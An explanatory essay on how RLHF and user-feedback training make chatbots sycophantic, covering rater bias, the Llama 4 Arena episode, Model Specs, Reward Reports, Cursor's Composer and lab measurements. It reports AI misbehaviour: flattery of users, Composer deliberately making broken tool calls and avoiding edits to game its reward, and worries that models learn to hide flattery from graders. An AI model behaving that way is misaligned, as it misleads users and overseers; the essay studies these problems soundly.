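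A small bias in the labels can have a large effect after training. Suppose raters prefer the answer that agrees with a user's mistake 60% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices exactly will score that answer 0.41 points higher, which is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4. In the earlier formula for the outcome of training, β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. By that formula, a model that agreed with the mistake 10% of the time before training will do so 20% of the time afterward if β is 0.5, and 86% of the time if β is 0.1.

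Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealized reward model with unlimited data. Under light training, sycophancy increases if the average reward is higher for agreeing with a false belief than for correcting it. They show that this gap depends on the average log-odds of the raters' choices, which can favor correction even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, raters might choose agreement 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 5% of the time in the tenth. The strong rejection would outweigh the nine mild preferences, and the reward would favor correction.

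To see how often reward models favor agreement, researchers added a user's wrong belief to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models usually favored correction, but they gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Using a reward model to select the best of several answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The experiment doesn't trace the preference for agreement to particular raters.

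Having several raters judge each pair helps only if their errors differ. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' shared working conditions may bias them all in the same direction. A lab that checks quality by measuring how often raters agree would not notice this bias.

### Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena vote

Lambert's example of comparisons going wrong is Meta's launch of Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, about three weeks before the GPT-4o update. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website then run by LMArena, type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta advertised a second-place score of 1417 for its Maverick model, but the score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta did not release. In his lecture on over-optimization, Lambert describes that version's answers as long, full of emojis and relentlessly enthusiastic.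 He was blunter at the time, calling the Arena model's character "juvenile" and the advertised results "fake" in Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), though he found the released model quite smart and reasonable in tone.

LMArena said on 8 April that Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference", according to a statement reposted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025). LMArena changed its leaderboard policies as a result. The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) that the released version of Maverick later ranked 32nd, but cautioned that score differences between models are often marginal. The customized version had fallen only from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for length and formatting.

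Arena, as the site now calls itself, also studied tone and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The experimental Maverick fell in the rankings once the analysis also accounted for sentiment and emojis. These are correlations, and cheerful answers might also be better in other ways. In a podcast interview that Willison quoted, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that ranked near the top.

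That supports Lambert's belief that user approval is easy to optimize for, even when users compare two answers. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, since an answer can be enthusiastic without agreeing with a user's mistakes. In its statement, LMArena also did not say whether Meta had trained on Arena votes or found another way to appeal to voters.

### What instructions can change

Arena gives its voters no detailed criteria, whereas a lab can tell paid raters to mark down flattery. Lambert concedes that labs often don't, because sycophancy reflects human biases that they tend not to think of when writing criteria. Excessive length and heavy formatting have similar origins, but he considers them easier to detect and fix.

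Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how much the criteria matter, using an AI judge in place of human raters. They selected 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for each. They did not mention sycophancy in the request, yet the criteria for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views". The researchers also prepared criteria that prioritized the opposite of each value, and trained a small Llama model separately on each set.

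After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to favor these values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test prompts on average, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposite criteria. The difference for supportiveness was 6 points. These effects are modest, and 20 values chosen at random produced differences in both directions. Still, well-meant instructions can accidentally encourage sycophancy, and different instructions can reduce it.

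A lab that buys comparisons can act on this between weekly batches by rewriting the criteria, discarding bad labels, bringing in raters who did not write the prompts, or adding more cases in which the user is wrong. A lab that relies on thumbs data can filter the clicks and lower their weight, but it can't tell millions of users what a thumbs-up should mean. Curation therefore gives a lab more control over the signal, but the model can still become sycophantic.

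## What does Lambert want labs to measure and avoid, and what have they done?

Clicks and paid comparisons can both reward flattery, so a lab also needs a way to detect it before release. Most of Lambert's advice on this is implicit in his criticism of OpenAI. His most explicit request is that every leading lab publish a Model Spec. He criticizes OpenAI for lacking tests and for using user data "without sufficient controls", but he doesn't specify what better tests or sufficient controls would be.

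### Tests and expert judgment

Lambert estimated that OpenAI's checks before a release produce hundreds of signals, and he could easily see why the company trusted them over its hands-on testers' doubts. AI researchers are good at raising benchmark scores and tend to trust a number over a gut feeling. With so many numbers, they can easily assume that nothing important is missing. But Lambert also quoted Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who holds that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, because the company is measuring the wrong thing.

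It follows that a lab that adds a reward should also add tests for its likely side effects, and that experts' doubts should sometimes outweigh good metrics. Lambert didn't turn this into a procedure, and doing so would be hard. He pointed out that labs often produce models that feel slightly odd in ways testers struggle to pin down. If every misgiving stopped a launch, labs would release very little. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, wanted a firmer rule. He would give the expert testers a veto, so that if they collectively thought something was off, the company would have to persuade them before launching.

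ChatGPT's memory makes testing even harder, because the same model can flatter one user and not another. Lambert said that to test for this, OpenAI would need invented users covering the whole range of normal use, which he considered almost impossible.

Two remedies from Meta's study of hearts are obvious candidates for controls on user data: comparing several weights and making the click reward conditional on helpfulness.

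### A Model Spec from every lab

OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy before the April update, so outsiders could tell that the flattery broke the company's own rules. In his 2026 lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert makes this his main argument for such documents. With a spec, users can tell whether a behavior is a bug, which the lab should fix, or a policy they dislike. Developers can tell which refusals are deliberate, and regulators have a standard to hold a company to.

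Lambert would rather labs publish a Model Spec than a system prompt. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, had explained that one writes the tests first and then looks for a system prompt that passes them. Readers of a published prompt therefore see only the wording that happened to work, and a spec would show them roughly what the tests were for. Lambert's example is Google's Gemini, which drew a backlash for forcing diversity into historical answers where it was factually wrong. He thought people would have forgiven this far more readily if Google had published a spec that listed factual accuracy as a goal, with examples from history.

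Anthropic's equivalent, a constitution, began in 2022 as a list of principles that a model used during training to criticize and revise its own answers. The final behavior was whatever that process produced. A Model Spec instead describes the intended behavior, so anyone can compare it with what the model does. Lambert thinks the two approaches are converging, since Anthropic's more recent documents describe at length what Claude should be like.

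Lambert also concedes that the main weakness of his proposal is that outsiders can't see how much effort a lab puts into following its spec. One lab may work hard to follow a mediocre spec while another barely follows an excellent one. With GPT-4o, for example, OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy but no release test for it. Mowshowitz wanted a test for everything in the Model Spec that a model might plausibly get wrong.

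A spec also can't show how a company chooses between models. Readers of OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, couldn't have learned that return visits had counted in favor of the April update.

### Should a model keep learning from its users?

Lambert extended his criticism in June 2025, in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*. He was responding to podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who considers continual learning a crucial missing piece of machine intelligence. Labs normally train a model, then serve it with fixed weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. A continual learner would keep updating its weights as people used it.

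Lambert's objection begins with algorithmic feeds, which already learn from each user by trial and error. TikTok can work out what someone likes within minutes. A language model understands people far better than a feed does, and people use it in something like private messaging. If a company trained its own model on each user's reactions, he wrote, the result would be "a technology I don't even want to try". He advised readers to be wary of end-to-end reinforcement learning "when you're part of the environment".

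In reinforcement learning, the environment is whatever the system acts on and gets its reward from. For a chess program, it is the board and the opponent. For a chatbot trained on its users' reactions, it includes the users, so the chatbot can raise its reward by changing what they want as well as by giving better answers.

In a footnote, Lambert mentions a policy white paper on this subject that he co-wrote in 2022. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, with Lambert as the fourth author, worked through the problem using an imaginary video app. The app picks each video from a record of what the user has watched and skipped, and its reward is total watch time. They distinguished three kinds of feedback, which carry over easily to a chatbot:

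| Feedback | Video app | Chatbot trained on clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Control: the system reacts to what it observes | Picks the next video from the viewing history | Writes the next reply from the conversation so far |
| Behavioral: the system revises its own rule for acting | Changes its picks to raise watch time | Changes its replies to raise approval |
| Exogenous: the world around the system shifts in response | Video makers turn to outrage to win recommendations | Users may come to expect praise and rate plain answers lower |

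The chatbot column is an extrapolation, since the paper came out nine months before ChatGPT. But its authors already asked whether people are part of a system's "state", the information that describes its situation. They also objected that technology companies in effect experiment on people without meeting the ethical standards for such research.

Gilbert and colleagues wrote that even where no algorithm learns continuously, a company's strategic deployment of machine learning can amount to "human-driven RL". This idea fits the GPT-4o episode better than the warning about continual learning does. When OpenAI's staff chose among candidate updates partly by how users reacted, they were doing by hand what a continual learner would do automatically. Users would have been part of the environment even if OpenAI had never trained on thumbs-up ratings.

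OpenAI's first explanation was that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. Gilbert and colleagues' paper warned that rewarding longer-term results isn't automatically better. A self-driving car that plans only a moment ahead may brake too late, but one that plans many miles ahead may drive slowly to save fuel and enrage other drivers. Similarly, rewarding a chatbot for whether someone is still a user next month would encourage it to shape that person's habits more than rewarding it for a click would.

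Their remedy was the Reward Report, a public document that a company would update for as long as it ran the system. The designers would list the kinds of feedback they had used in training and the performance metrics they had considered, justify their choice of rewards, and state when they would reconsider. The report would describe what the company is optimizing, which a Model Spec leaves out because it covers only how a model should behave. With a Reward Report for the April update, outsiders would have known about the thumbs reward before the launch instead of a week after it.

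### Lambert's alternatives

Lambert offered Interconnects readers two alternatives. One is memory, which lets a chatbot look up past conversations and avoid repeating a mistake without changing its weights. The other is to wait until models running on people's own devices can learn from their users there. He hoped open models would let each person have a specialized one. The big labs have little reason to build these, because they save money by serving a few models to many people. He said he would be happy with continual learning if companies' incentives were aligned with users' interests.

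Both alternatives keep a company from training on intimate reactions, which was his main worry in that post. They do less to prevent sycophancy, which memory had already made worse for some GPT-4o users. A personal model could learn to flatter its owner with no company involved, if the owner rewarded flattery. Unlike the model trained by Williams and colleagues, it wouldn't need to identify which users to target, because it would have only one.

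### Can a lab train on user reactions safely?

In his RLHF textbook, Lambert calls implicit feedback "a potential solution" to the mismatch between what paid raters choose and what users want. Implicit feedback comes from what people do rather than how they rate, such as asking for a new answer, closing the tab or sending an angry message. He warns that a more specific reward is easier to exploit than pairwise preferences. He expects labs to keep the pairwise data and add training objectives to steer the model, so user reactions would supplement curated comparisons.

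Mowshowitz went further in his reaction to OpenAI's post-mortem, predicting that using thumbs ratings or A/B tests as feedback would drive sycophancy to an absurd level. He expected similar trouble wherever the best result for the typical user differs from the best result on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a style of reply benefits 99 users by one point each and harms the hundredth by 200. Nearly everyone would click thumbs-up and an A/B test would look excellent, but the average effect would be a loss of about one point. Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI had not promised to stop using binary ratings as a reward and use them only for assessment.

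Lambert's case against A/B tests is stronger than his case against thumbs ratings alone, because a company can stop using those ratings as a reward and still choose its releases by popularity. But as a general rule, his objection is too broad, and the best counterexample comes from programming.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the code-editor company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on its users' behavior. Each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, turns their responses into rewards, updates the weights and runs a set of tests. If the tests show no significant regression, it releases the new version. Because the cycle is short, the training data comes from the version being trained, or nearly the same version. Older data would increase the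 risk of over-optimization.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest. The first two are weak evidence that the code got better, because they measure something close to what the training rewards.

Composer also found loopholes in its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call (such as a malformed request to read a file or run a command), and Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting such calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Without a change to the reward, it would have edited less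 and less. The team noticed the problem because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code, and it changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done, so each attempt becomes a kind of bug report, provided the reward captures what users want. A programmer whose code breaks will usually find out and complain, but if a chatbot wrongly tells someone that their partner is to blame, that person may never find out, and may be grateful. The Cursor example therefore supports training on user behavior where mistakes are discovered quickly and the company also watches for side effects. It doesn't show that the same approach would be safe for personal advice.

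### What OpenAI changed

Before April 2025, the tests that could block an OpenAI launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The company measured hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat these and other behavior problems, including personality, as possible reasons to stop a launch, even based on qualitative signals and even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, add an opt-in "alpha" phase, and describe known limitations with every update. These commitments closely match Lambert's criticism, but OpenAI did not promise to stop training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

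OpenAI published sycophancy scores three months later in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). According to the card, the company scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training GPT-5. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower scores are better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 0.052 and the slower reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

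That is a large improvement, and the A/B figures are particularly useful because they come from real traffic. But a score used as a reward is no longer an independent check. OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader produced both the reward and the test results. If it did, GPT-5 may partly have learned to flatter in ways the grader misses. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz welcomed the reduction in obvious flattery but expected that training against one behavior would eventually teach models to hide it from the people they flatter.

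OpenAI then turned to emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new test sets in October 2025, after work with more than 170 mental health experts. By the following summer, OpenAI regularly reported on reliance but not on sycophancy. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on sycophancy. In its long simulated conversations with deliberately difficult users, 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with the policy on emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor. OpenAI did not consider that difference statistically significant. These scores don't measure sycophancy, because a chatbot may discourage dependence and still agree with a user's mistakes.

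The same card reports that compliance in the self-harm conversations fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the model anyway, saying that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses and that it would investigate the discrepancy. This differs from April 2025 because the online experiments measured undesirable responses as well as user satisfaction, and the offline test was deliberately severe. Still, OpenAI promised only to consider blocking a launch, which leaves it free to decide which evidence counts.

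OpenAI now requires some alignment tests earlier. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes evaluations that a model must pass before the company's own staff can use it widely. OpenAI introduced them because Astra is highly capable at cyberattacks, so they are evidence that a model's behavior can delay its deployment, but not that flattery would.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) breaks down sycophancy by topic. Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April and found about 38,000 in which someone wanted advice on what to do in their own life. An automatic grader judged whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, and kept its praise in proportion. By this measure, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about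 spirituality.

Anthropic chose to work on relationships because they accounted for more sycophantic conversations in total. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, and 25% of those were sycophantic, which was about a third of all the sycophantic ones. Spirituality made up less than 5%, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site, which reports that Claude sometimes played along as a fortune teller when people asked for tarot or astrology readings.

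Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which users pushed back, compared with 9% of those in which they didn't. To reduce this, Anthropic wrote artificial relationship scenarios that imitated the pushback, had Claude produce two responses to each, and had another copy of Claude grade them against the constitution. Researchers then tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, which users had shared by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They gave the new models the first part of each conversation as if the models had written the earlier replies themselves, and graded what came next. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

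The researchers caution that many other things changed between the two models, so they can't credit the new training data with the whole improvement. Claude also did all the grading. Still, their approach is close to what Mowshowitz had asked for, because the ratings helped find hard cases for a test and the training reward came from written principles.

Anthropic also checks whether it has overcorrected, which measuring flattery alone would not show. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, it reported much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are needlessly discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.

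### Do labs disclose how they use thumbs data?

These accounts of training don't show whether either company still uses thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks in a reward. OpenAI lists information that users "provide or generate" among its training data for GPT-5.6, which could include ratings. The same card describes a test made of conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, so OpenAI does use some feedback for assessment. Its short description of how it trained GPT-6 Astra doesn't mention user feedback. OpenAI did say that it continuously trained GPT-5's router, the component that decided which model should answer, on signals that included which responses users preferred and when they switched models.

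Anthropic discloses that it used rated conversations in its stress tests, but doesn't say whether ratings also enter training in some other way. Cursor discloses the most of the three about learning from users, though it describes training on what programmers do with Composer's work, not on thumbs ratings. A company that published the kind of Reward Report Gilbert and colleagues proposed would have to list any such signal and defend its use.
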